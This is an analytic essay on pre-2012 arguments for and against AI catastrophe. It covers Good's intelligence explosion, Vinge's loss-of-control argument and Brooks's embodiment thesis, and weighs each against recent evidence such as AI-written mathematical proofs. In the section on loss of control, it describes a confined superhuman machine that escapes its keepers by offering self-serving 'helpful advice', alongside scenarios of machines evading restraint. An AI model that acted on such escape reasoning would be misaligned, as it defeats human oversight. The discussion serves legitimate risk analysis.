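# Arguments against AI catastrophe from before deep learning: which premises failed and which held

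## The catastrophe argument and its skeptics before deep learning

The fear that machines might outthink people and take control of the future is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the remark in a timeline of early warnings. Over the half century after Turing's remark, the fear developed into the catastrophe argument, which has three steps: machines will come to exceed human abilities, escape human control, and do harm on the scale of civilization.

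In the 1990s and 2000s, a number of roboticists, computer scientists, economists and science writers gave reasons to doubt the catastrophe argument. Here, "skeptic" means anyone who rejected the argument or thought the danger remote, and "alarmist" means anyone who accepted it or took it as a serious prospect. Neither word is a judgment. Both sides relied on premises, which are individual claims that can be true or false regardless of whether the conclusion is true. Nearly all of these people wrote before 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) began to become the dominant way of building AI. They were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and many of their guesses can now be checked against the evidence.

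### From human-level machines to catastrophe

The central idea came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and built the best-known version of the argument around it. He named the runaway "the Singularity", a point past which he thought people's existing models of the world would be useless.

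Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Computers reach the level of human intelligence.
2. They design better successors, faster than people could, and leave human ability behind.
3. People lose the power to restrain or correct them.
4. The machines do harm on the scale of civilization, whether or not anyone meant them to.

The alarmists relied on hardware trends to predict when human-level machines would arrive. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's raw computing power and used the rate at which computers were improving to predict when they would match it. Experts disagreed about how powerful the brain was. Most participants at a 1992 workshop described by Vinge accepted Moravec's estimate, but one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single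 neurons compute much more than people generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, the Singularity might never come. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that thinking machines would probably arrive only once the hardware was well beyond the brain's.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also has a gap, because a machine that can improve its successor a little need not set off a runaway process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, addressed this in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off *k* further improvements on average, one initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. This sum is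 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit if *k* is 1 or more. With Yudkowsky's illustrative value of 0.9994, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements, but at 1.0006 it never does. Slow, steady work by human engineers could therefore carry AI over a threshold with very sudden results. Nobody had measured *k* for AI, so the comparison showed how a jump could happen but not whether one would.

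Vinge's argument about loss of control was a reply to Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist who thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or restricting them with rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the readers would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favor the rivals. He also thought this economic and military competition would defeat any attempt at a ban.

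Yudkowsky (2006) placed the problem earlier, with the builders. Researchers might combine algorithms that work without deeply understanding the whole system, and believe for no good reason that it would be friendly. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes a route to catastrophe in which no machine escapes. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. In the passage, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide.

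Accounts of the harm varied even more. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had already written that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give machines the aim of serving people. Vinge listed extinction as one possibility and doubted that it was the scariest. Moravec, in a later book that Joy quoted, compared robots to the northern mammals that crossed the isthmus of Panama after it rose and displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would similarly bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live, though governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Joy worried most that robots able to build more robots might soon become numerous,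 whereas a bomb goes off only once. He feared engineered organisms and nanotechnology for the same reason.

So the alarmists agreed more on their conclusion than on the argument for it. Joy's self-copying robots could be dangerous without any intelligence explosion, so refuting Good would have left much of Joy's argument intact. Kaczynski's drift into dependence requires neither an explosion nor self-copying machines. Good himself was partly hopeful in 1965. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he even said that human survival depended on building one early.

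### How engineers built AI before 2012, and what changed

For most of this period, people wrote AI programs by hand. To build the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and turned what they learned into rules, such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, then suspect this infection." MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, used several hundred of these rules and could not handle any case they did not cover.

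When programmers couldn't write adequate rules for a task, they used search. Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It worked through the legal moves in a position, the possible replies, and so on, many moves deep. It scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters, then played the move that led to the best score, assuming good play by the opponent. By IBM's count, as given in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov examined three.

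Neural networks also existed, but they were small. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum in slightly altered form. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained such networks to read handwritten digits, and their best-known one had about 60,000 weights. Few people on either side of the argument about catastrophe expected much of the method, and Yudkowsky compared some early researchers' hopes for it to alchemy. The mainstream was moving toward probability and statistical learning, which, according to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, brought the field closer to statistics, control theory and neuroscience. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought that AI researchers had failed for decades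 to give computers anything like common sense and had then given up without admitting it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called what remained more of a craft than a branch of science.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network with about 60 million weights in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Other groups soon switched to deep networks.

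The procedure behind that result, gradient descent, was decades old. It starts with a network whose weights are random, so that its answers are worthless. The engineers feed in an example with a known answer and compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's output is. They then calculate, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Finally the program moves each weight a small step downhill:

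new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Training continues with one batch of examples after another until the budget runs out. It keeps weights that help detect a dog's ear because they lower the loss, without anyone specifying what an ear looks like.

The scale was new in 2012. The Toronto group had 1.2 million labeled photographs and two graphics processors sold for video games, which turned out to be very good at the multiplications involved. Language models extended the same method. Each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word, so people do not have to label anything, and most of the internet can serve as training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Developers usually then train such a model to answer questions and carry out tasks, after which the same model can handle translation, programming and medical questions.

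An engineer could inspect an expert system to see why it had given its answer, but a language model's weights are billions of numbers that no person chose, and explaining what they do has become a research field. Writers on both sides of the old debate had to guess how AI software would be produced, and hardly any of them predicted systems like this.

### The skeptics and the *IEEE Spectrum* issue of June 2008

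The skeptics had different reasons for doubt, and some would have disagreed sharply with each other. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tied intelligence to having a body and expected people to merge with their machines. Lanier thought software was so brittle that faster chips would not make up for it. The science writer John Horgan stressed how little neuroscientists knew about how a brain makes a mind. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, believed that enthusiasts badly underrated the complexity of life and intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that raw processing power would not solve every problem and that being able to picture a future easily was no evidence that it would happen. Eric Baum, a computer scientist, argued in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* that evolution had already done most of the computing behind human intelligence.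 The economist Robin Hanson fully expected machines as capable as people but doubted that any one of them would suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. He and Yudkowsky debated this question at length online in late 2008. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for the idea of smart contracts, thought specialized programs would keep outperforming general ones.

Five of the eight had appeared together a few months before that debate, when *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted much of its June 2008 issue to the subject. The contributors to *The Singularity* (2008) included Zorpette, Horgan, Brooks, Hanson, two neuroscientists, a philosopher, researchers in nanotechnology and semiconductors, and a panel of well-known technologists and scientists who each gave an opinion in a paragraph or two. Vinge's contribution came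 last. The editors had mostly looked for people who were, in the words of IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, "not on record as either embracing singularity dogma or rejecting it", though the word "dogma" suggests that the magazine itself was skeptical.

Much of the issue criticized ideas other than the catastrophe argument. Inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularity enthusiast, expected people to upload their minds into computers and live indefinitely. IEEE Spectrum directed most of its scorn at that hope and treated machine consciousness as central to every version of the singularity. But Good's definition doesn't include consciousness, and a machine that designs better machines is just as dangerous without it. Horgan could therefore be right about uploading without weakening the catastrophe argument.

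The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more relevant criticism, because he objected to extrapolating from trends. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008) gives the example of brain implants and sensors, which let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute in 2006. If that trend continued, thought would reach computers as fast as speech does by 2020, but the projection ignored the exhausting concentration each bit required. This is a fair warning about extrapolations such as Moravec's hardware calculation, though a flaw in the argument for a date does not show that the date is wrong.

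The panel was more divided than the magazine's tone suggested. Hofstadter, Pinker and Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, were doubtful, while the computer designer Gordon Bell broadly supported the idea and the mathematician John Casti thought it scientifically sound. Both camps felt outnumbered in these years. Lanier complained that many of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the coming doom. Six years later, Yudkowsky could find no major technical work on AI as a global risk to cite.

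Several of these people's premises began as claims about AI in general, and someone only later used them as reassurance. Such a claim can be right about engineering without giving any reason to doubt a catastrophe. Brooks came to his views on bodies by building robotic insects. The observation that reasoning is easy for machines and walking is hard is named after Moravec, who was an alarmist. Lanier wrote that his main objection to faith in AI was practical, because it led people to put up with bad software.

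### Never, much later, only gradually, harmless

Some skeptics thought that a step of the catastrophe argument would never happen, while others thought only that it would happen much later. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, rejected the intelligence explosion in the 2008 issue. He expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, but no runaway, because exponential growth always uses up its resources. Hofstadter doubted that it would come within a couple of centuries, but he thought the consequences would be enormous if it ever did, because humans would no longer be the planet's highest sentient beings. A view like Hofstadter's is reassuring only for a limited time, and if the estimate is wrong, that time may end without warning.

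Brooks relied on the other two conclusions. He saw no reason to think machines could not match people in principle, but he expected the change to be gradual. Gradual change does not refute any step of the argument, but it gives people time to notice trouble and respond, which helps a lot if they use it. When Joy took his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis told him much the same thing, that the changes would come slowly and people would get used to them. This did not reassure Joy. Brooks also concluded that the machines would be harmless, since people would build the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so stay ahead of them. This is the most reassuring of the four conclusions, because it would hold even if superhuman machines arrived tomorrow.

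The same premise can fail as a reason for "never" and hold up as a reason for "later", so it matters which conclusion its holders drew. Judging a premise fairly takes four questions:

1. What exactly did its holders claim, at its strongest and in their own terms?
2. Did the claim come true, on the evidence up to December 2026?
3. If it did not, does a weaker version survive?
4. Did the reassurance depend on it?

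The second and third questions settle the verdict, which is one of four:

- Held: events bore out the claim as its holders stated it.
- Held in a weaker form: the claim as stated was wrong, but a narrower one is true and still supports part of what the original supported.
- Failed: the evidence contradicts the claim, and whatever is left of it is too thin to support anything.
- Still open: the evidence does not decide the matter, often because the event in question has not happened yet.

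The fourth question needs a separate answer because a premise can fail without making anyone less safe. In the 2008 issue, for example, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a picture and asking for a short description of the objects in it and how they relate to one another. They observed in Zorpette and Horgan's report that no program came close to doing this, and they counted image understanding among the great unsolved problems of AI. That was correct in 2008. If a reader had inferred that the ability was generations away, that premise would have failed, because language models trained on both pictures and text now describe photographs on request. But Koch and Tononi offered the test as evidence about inner experience, which the catastrophe argument does not require, and no reassurance about danger depended on it.

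## Does intelligence need a body?

Brooks based his robots on a theory about where AI research had gone wrong. Researchers had spent thirty years teaching computers to manipulate symbols but very little time connecting those symbols to the physical world, and he thought no machine would become intelligent without that connection. The theory is very reassuring if it is right, because an AI that needs a body can advance only as fast as engineers can build and test bodies, which is slow, expensive and easy for outsiders to see. Brooks meant the theory as advice to other engineers, so its strongest version is in his engineering papers, not his comments on the Singularity.

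### Robots, dictionaries and know-how

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argued against Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. On this view, a vision program describes a scene in symbols (a box, some bananas, the bananas above the box) and a separate reasoning program works out how to get the bananas. The reasoning program would run just as well if the word "bananas" were replaced with "lamps". Brooks objected that no single description suits every purpose. A robot that has to decide whether the bananas are rotten needs different information from one that has to reach them. When programmers invent the symbols before they work on perception, the symbols end up matching nothing that a camera or a gripper can supply.

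He proposed instead the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that to build an intelligent system, engineers must ground its representations in the physical world through sensors and actuators (such as motors and grippers). Typed input and output did not count, and the system had to draw all its knowledge from its sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Engineers could then skip most of the work of describing the world to the machine, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough needs little description of it.

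Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from people's desks. One part of its program found cans and steered the wheels until the arm was in line with one, but it sent no signal to the arm. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started reaching once the wheels stopped. The hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot would carry it off, although nobody had programmed it to accept one. Earlier robots had built a model of the room and planned their movements inside the model. Brooks (1991) pointed out in *Intelligence Without Reason* that these robots were painfully slow, even in rooms that engineers had simplified for them. He concluded that a complete internal model of the surroundings was impossible to obtain and that a robot could act competently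 without one.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised a related problem about meaning in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts his best-known illustration, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. The learner never gets from the words to the things they refer to. A computer that has only symbols is in the same position, and any meaning in its output is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad thought engineers could solve this. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, which starts with two kinds of representation that are not symbols: copies of sensory input, used to tell inputs apart, and reduced versions that keep only the features that identify a category. The names of those categories are grounded, and a system can combine them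 to define further words, just as someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence that combines the two.

Harnad's argument is easy to confuse with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook well enough to answer questions in it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that Searle thought the system would still understand nothing if someone added cameras and microphones. On his view, a robot would understand no more than a chatbot, so his argument doesn't support the idea that chatbots lack understanding because they lack bodies.

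In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, argued that most of what people know is practical skill that they cannot write down as facts and rules. Every rule needs another rule for when to apply it, and he thought this regress stops only because people's bodies, needs and past practice make some features of a situation stand out as relevant. Dreyfus had more respect for neural networks, since they don't need rules, but he doubted that a network would generalize from examples as people do unless it had something like human needs and a human body.

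By the mid-2000s this was an established school. Pfeifer and Bongard, in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), described embodiment as the idea that "the body is required for intelligence". But they called the embodied approach mandatory only for AI that aims to understand intelligence, not for AI that aims to produce useful algorithms or robots. Brooks went further in his foreword, praising the book for questioning "whether there can truly be disembodied reasoning".

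Three claims run together in this literature, and each could be true without the others:

- Reasoning: a machine without a body cannot reason well across many subjects.
- Meaning: a machine that has never sensed or acted does not grasp what words mean, or grasps much less than people do.
- Physical skill: a machine cannot learn to walk, grip and handle things without practice in a body.

The evidence for the claim about physical skill comes from robots. Language models are a good test of the other two claims because they are almost exactly the kind of machine Brooks said engineers should stop building.

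### Reasoning without a body

Language models take typed input and produce typed output, and they learned most of what they know from text and code. The newest ones also train on pictures, but they have not learned by moving around and physically interacting with things. The physical grounding hypothesis implies that this approach should not lead to intelligence.

Mathematics has given the clearest results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and that 63 percent of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. Three proofs were withdrawn within days and 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples.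 A program can sometimes find a counterexample by brute search, much as Deep Blue found chess moves, but a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases with one argument.

The proofs also used ideas from one field in another. Roman Sauer is a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favorite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave in the long run. He found this trick, and two papers built on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less related. "I am stunned," he wrote. The model took the trick from people, but a human mathematician would have done the same, and much of a mathematician's job is recognizing where an old trick applies.

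On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several Lean checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

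Three days later Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI followed with its own. The determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers have the same formula, except that half the terms in the determinant carry minus signs. There is a fast method for computing the determinant, but VP ≠ VNP means that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. According to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), computer scientists had treated the problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the biggest question in their field.

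*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

One reply in defense of the body is that people with bodies did some of the work. This is true of the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that by his account Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The claim is much less true of the October results. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's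 *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

Another reply is that a proof checker catches a language model's mistakes at once, as the office did for Herbert, so the model doesn't need a perfect internal picture. Feedback clearly helps, and Brooks had a point about that. But a proof checker is itself a program with typed input and output, which he had ruled out. Also, only 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof.

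The best reply is that mathematics is the easiest case for a disembodied machine. Turing thought so. In a 1948 essay that Brooks discusses, he looked for fields in which a machine could think without much contact with the outside world, and recommended games and codebreaking. However, he thought learning languages depended too much on "sense organs and locomotion", and disembodied machines ended up learning language first. Not everyone in the embodied school exempted mathematics, either. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build even abstract mathematics out of bodily experience, with sets as containers and numbers as steps along a path.

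The catastrophe argument depends on abilities that are easier to build without a body. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines, and designing AI is mostly mathematics and software. A system that could do this work but couldn't pick up a soda can would still meet the part of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine that the argument needs.

Brooks was right to criticize hand-written symbol systems. They stalled for roughly the reasons he and Dreyfus gave: nobody could write down enough rules, or know in advance which descriptions would be useful. But he was wrong about what would work instead. He remarked in a footnote to the 1990 paper that his approach had nothing to do with neural networks, yet neural networks trained on a vast amount of writing learned useful representations without anyone specifying them and without a body.

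### What text-trained networks know about color, places and feet

A machine might prove theorems without understanding what "red" means. Researchers have tested this possibility by looking for representations of the physical world's structure inside networks trained only on text.

In an early test from 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the numbers language models use to represent color words with a standard color space, in which the distance between two colors approximates how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched significantly better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colors than for cool ones. The models learned only from text, so the way people write about orange must contain some information about where it lies between red and yellow.

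Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did the same for space and time in a paper first released in 2023. Their tool, the linear probe, is simple. When a model reads the name of a city, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The researchers look for one fixed set of weights that turns the list into a coordinate:

latitude ≈ *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Researchers fit a probe to read the locations of some places from a model's internal activations, then test it on other places. In Meta's Llama 2 models, probes recovered the locations of places they had not been fitted on, and similar probes recovered the dates of historical figures and news events. A critic might object that representing the world is different from having direct contact with it. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already addressed this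 second objection in a simpler setting. They trained a small network on written moves from the board game Othello, found a representation of the board in its activations, and altered it. The network's next moves changed to suit the altered position, which showed that it was using the representation.

People often write down facts like these, but they less often write down how a thing feels in the hand. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. People had already scored each word on 18 dimensions, including how pleasant it was, how easy it was to picture, and how much they experienced it by smell, by touch or by moving their legs. The models received the same instructions.

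The figures that follow come from the 2023 preprint of *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues). They are rank correlations, where 1 means the model and people put the words in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| What the words were rated on | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
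| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the word is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience by foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models agreed with people at above 0.90 on whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. They did worst on the senses and the body, as Harnad and Brooks would have expected. That is good evidence for the claim about meaning, at least for these models.

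Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 was trained on images, and its improvement across the 18 dimensions was largest on those most closely tied to sight, with a correlation of 0.77. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the images helped, but they acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed little else about how the models differ, so other changes may have contributed. GPT-4 also improved on feet and legs, though neither model has a body. On taste, it agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it did not on smell, hearing or most kinds of movement.

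In May 2026, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou published *The Grounding Gap*, a follow-up with newer models and a less structured test. They asked 21 models for four properties or situations that each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", brought to mind. They sorted the answers into four kinds: things sensed or done, feelings and inner states, social matters, and word associations. Then they checked whether the words that led people to mention feelings, for example, also led the models to do so. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38, while the answers of two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models relied heavily on word associations and named too few feelings. Bigger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

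When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including color, taste, emotion and movement, the gap mostly closed. The best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and on this test bigger models did do better. The models evidently have most of the information about how words relate to experience but don't use it unless prompted. The researchers also found internal features that tracked these dimensions in two small models from Google. Amplifying the feature for social content raised the share of social answers by about 15 percentage points. The sensory ratings were again the weakest for those two models.

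The low correlation in the free-association result is evidence that models organize abstract concepts differently from people, but weaker evidence that they don't grasp them. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of "law" before "anger" has not misunderstood the word. Part of the difference also comes from the final training that developers use to prepare models for customers, since versions without it were moderately closer to people.

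### Borrowed bodies

The best way to defend the claim about meaning is to accept all these results and explain them. The people who wrote the training text had bodies and wrote about burning their tongues and stubbing their toes, so the text is already grounded and the model inherits that grounding second-hand. Xu and colleagues mention a version of this idea, in which language serves as a surrogate body, and compare it to how people born blind learn about colors. Studies they cite found that people born blind understand and respond to color concepts much as sighted people do.

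This explains the pattern in the numbers well. Knowledge borrowed from text should be good on subjects people write about a lot and poor on those they rarely describe, such as how much the word "staircase" involves their legs. It also explains why the models needed so much text. Xu and colleagues quote an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read. A child learns to talk from far less, perhaps because the child can look at a thing while hearing its name.

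The argument that language models are grounded through the bodies of the people who wrote their training text does not save the premise that an intelligent machine needs a body of its own. Brooks's hypothesis was about what engineers had to build. If the writers' bodies provide enough grounding, the machine does not need one, and an AI company can train it on text instead of building robots. Language models could not have existed without embodied people to write that text, but this does not limit what the models can do now that the text exists.

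Lacking a body might still limit what AI systems can find out. A system that knows the world only through old reports cannot discover a fact that no one has reported. This restricts research in physics and medicine, where someone has to run the experiment, though a laboratory technician can do that by following the model's instructions. The limit hardly applies in mathematics, as became clear in 2026.

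A stricter version of Harnad's position holds that behavior cannot settle whether a system represents meanings. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates grounding as a constraint on general intelligence. On this view, if a system's representations are tied to each other by statistics and not to things in the world, the system does not represent meanings, however apt its output. This is compatible with anything the models do, so nobody can use it to predict what they will fail at. If an ungrounded system can produce all the right words, including those of a working plan, its lack of real meaning does not protect people from that plan.

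### From bodies to world models

Most prominent critics of language models no longer ask for a body. They ask for a world model, which is a network that predicts how a situation will change:

next state = *f*(current state, action)

With a good *f*, a machine can predict where different series of actions would lead and carry out the best one. Yann LeCun, whose digit-reading networks were among the successes of the 1990s, has been the best-known advocate of this approach. He set out a design in 2022 and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company around the idea. His networks learn largely from video and predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, so they can keep track of a car while ignoring fluttering leaves. Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet photographs were the basis of the 2012 contest, made a similar case in late 2025 for what she calls spatial intelligence.

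LeCun's favorite argument is a piece of arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

A large language model trains on around 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A small child has already taken in about as much data by eye as the model got from nearly all the public text there is. But raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one second of video is almost identical to the next. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason. They can still touch, hear and move around, so their case is stronger evidence against the importance of sight than against the importance of having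 a body.

He also argued, from 2023 on, that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer has less than a one in 20,000 chance of being correct. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and cannot be undone. Current models review their work and abandon approaches that fail, and with a proof checker they can find which line is wrong. The prediction is hard to reconcile with a 17-million-line proof.

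The world-model position descends from Brooks's but disagrees with it about internal models. Brooks said a robot should do without a complete internal model because the world itself was better, while LeCun thinks the lack of an internal model holds machines back. They agree only that language is not enough. Since a network can learn from video without touching anything, the claim that intelligence needs a body has become a claim that it needs to have watched the world, which is much easier for developers to arrange. Chlapanis and colleagues are closer to the older view. They suspect that more text and larger models won't close the gap they measured, and they cite Brooks's 1991 work among the possible alternatives.

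A fair test would train two models with the same text and the same amount of computation, but also give one of them video and recordings of robots' actions. Both would then be tested on physical problems that nobody has written about, and on mathematics, programming and long-range planning. If the model with the extra data did much better at everything, LeCun would be right, and a milder form of the claim about reasoning would be plausible again. If it did better only at the physical problems, world models would be important for robotics but have little to do with intelligence in general. Developers have no commercial reason to run this test at full scale, because they would have to pay for a frontier model with some training data deliberately left out. The evidence so far is piecemeal. Images seem to have helped GPT-4 with words about sight, but in the 2026 study, models that handle images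 were no closer to people in how they described abstract words.

### Verdicts

Brooks said evidence should decide whether reasoning needs a body, and the evidence now shows that it doesn't. Machines with no sensors or motors of their own have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in one case for 167 years. Bodies probably do let people learn from far less data, but needing more data only made language models expensive to train, and developers paid for it. The argument against catastrophe depended on this premise, because it implied that dangerous reasoning could arrive only through robots, slowly and visibly.

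The premise that word meaning needs a body held in a weaker form. The strong version, that text alone teaches a machine nothing about what words refer to, is wrong, and the work on color and geography had already made it implausible by 2023. The rating studies support the narrower claim that a machine that learns only from text has a thinner grasp of smell, touch and movement than people have. Whether any of this amounts to meaning in Harnad's full sense is a philosophical question that correlations cannot settle. The premise offers little reassurance about AI catastrophe either way, because a machine can arrange a shipment by email without knowing what the crate feels like to lift.

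## Do the skills that took evolution longest stay hardest for machines?

Brooks also argued for starting with bodies from the timeline of evolution, an argument that does not depend on how words get their meaning. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, but the first fish and other vertebrates only about 550 million years ago. Insects followed 450 million years ago, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. People in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago. Farming began 19,000 years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so writing has existed for about one part in 700,000 of the history of life. Expert knowledge goes back only a few centuries. Some of these dates are off (most archaeologists put the start of farming nearer 12,000 years ago), but correcting them would not change the pattern.

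Brooks concluded that reasoning, language, problem solving and expertise are all "rather simple" once a creature has "the essence of being and reacting", by which he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He took this ability to be the hard part because evolution spent most of its time on it. In 1990, his argument could comfort anyone who feared thinking machines. Computers could play chess well, but robots had trouble crossing a cluttered room, which suggested that AI researchers had barely started on the hard part.

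Moravec had noticed the same contrast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and he explained it twenty years later in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Our ancestors had to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, which depended on recognizing things and finding their way around. Hundreds of millions of years of selection made the brain extremely good at those tasks. Arithmetic didn't help them survive, so people do it with brain circuitry that evolved for other purposes. Moravec estimated that a person uses hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes to do a calculation that a few hundred specially wired neurons could do in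 milliseconds.

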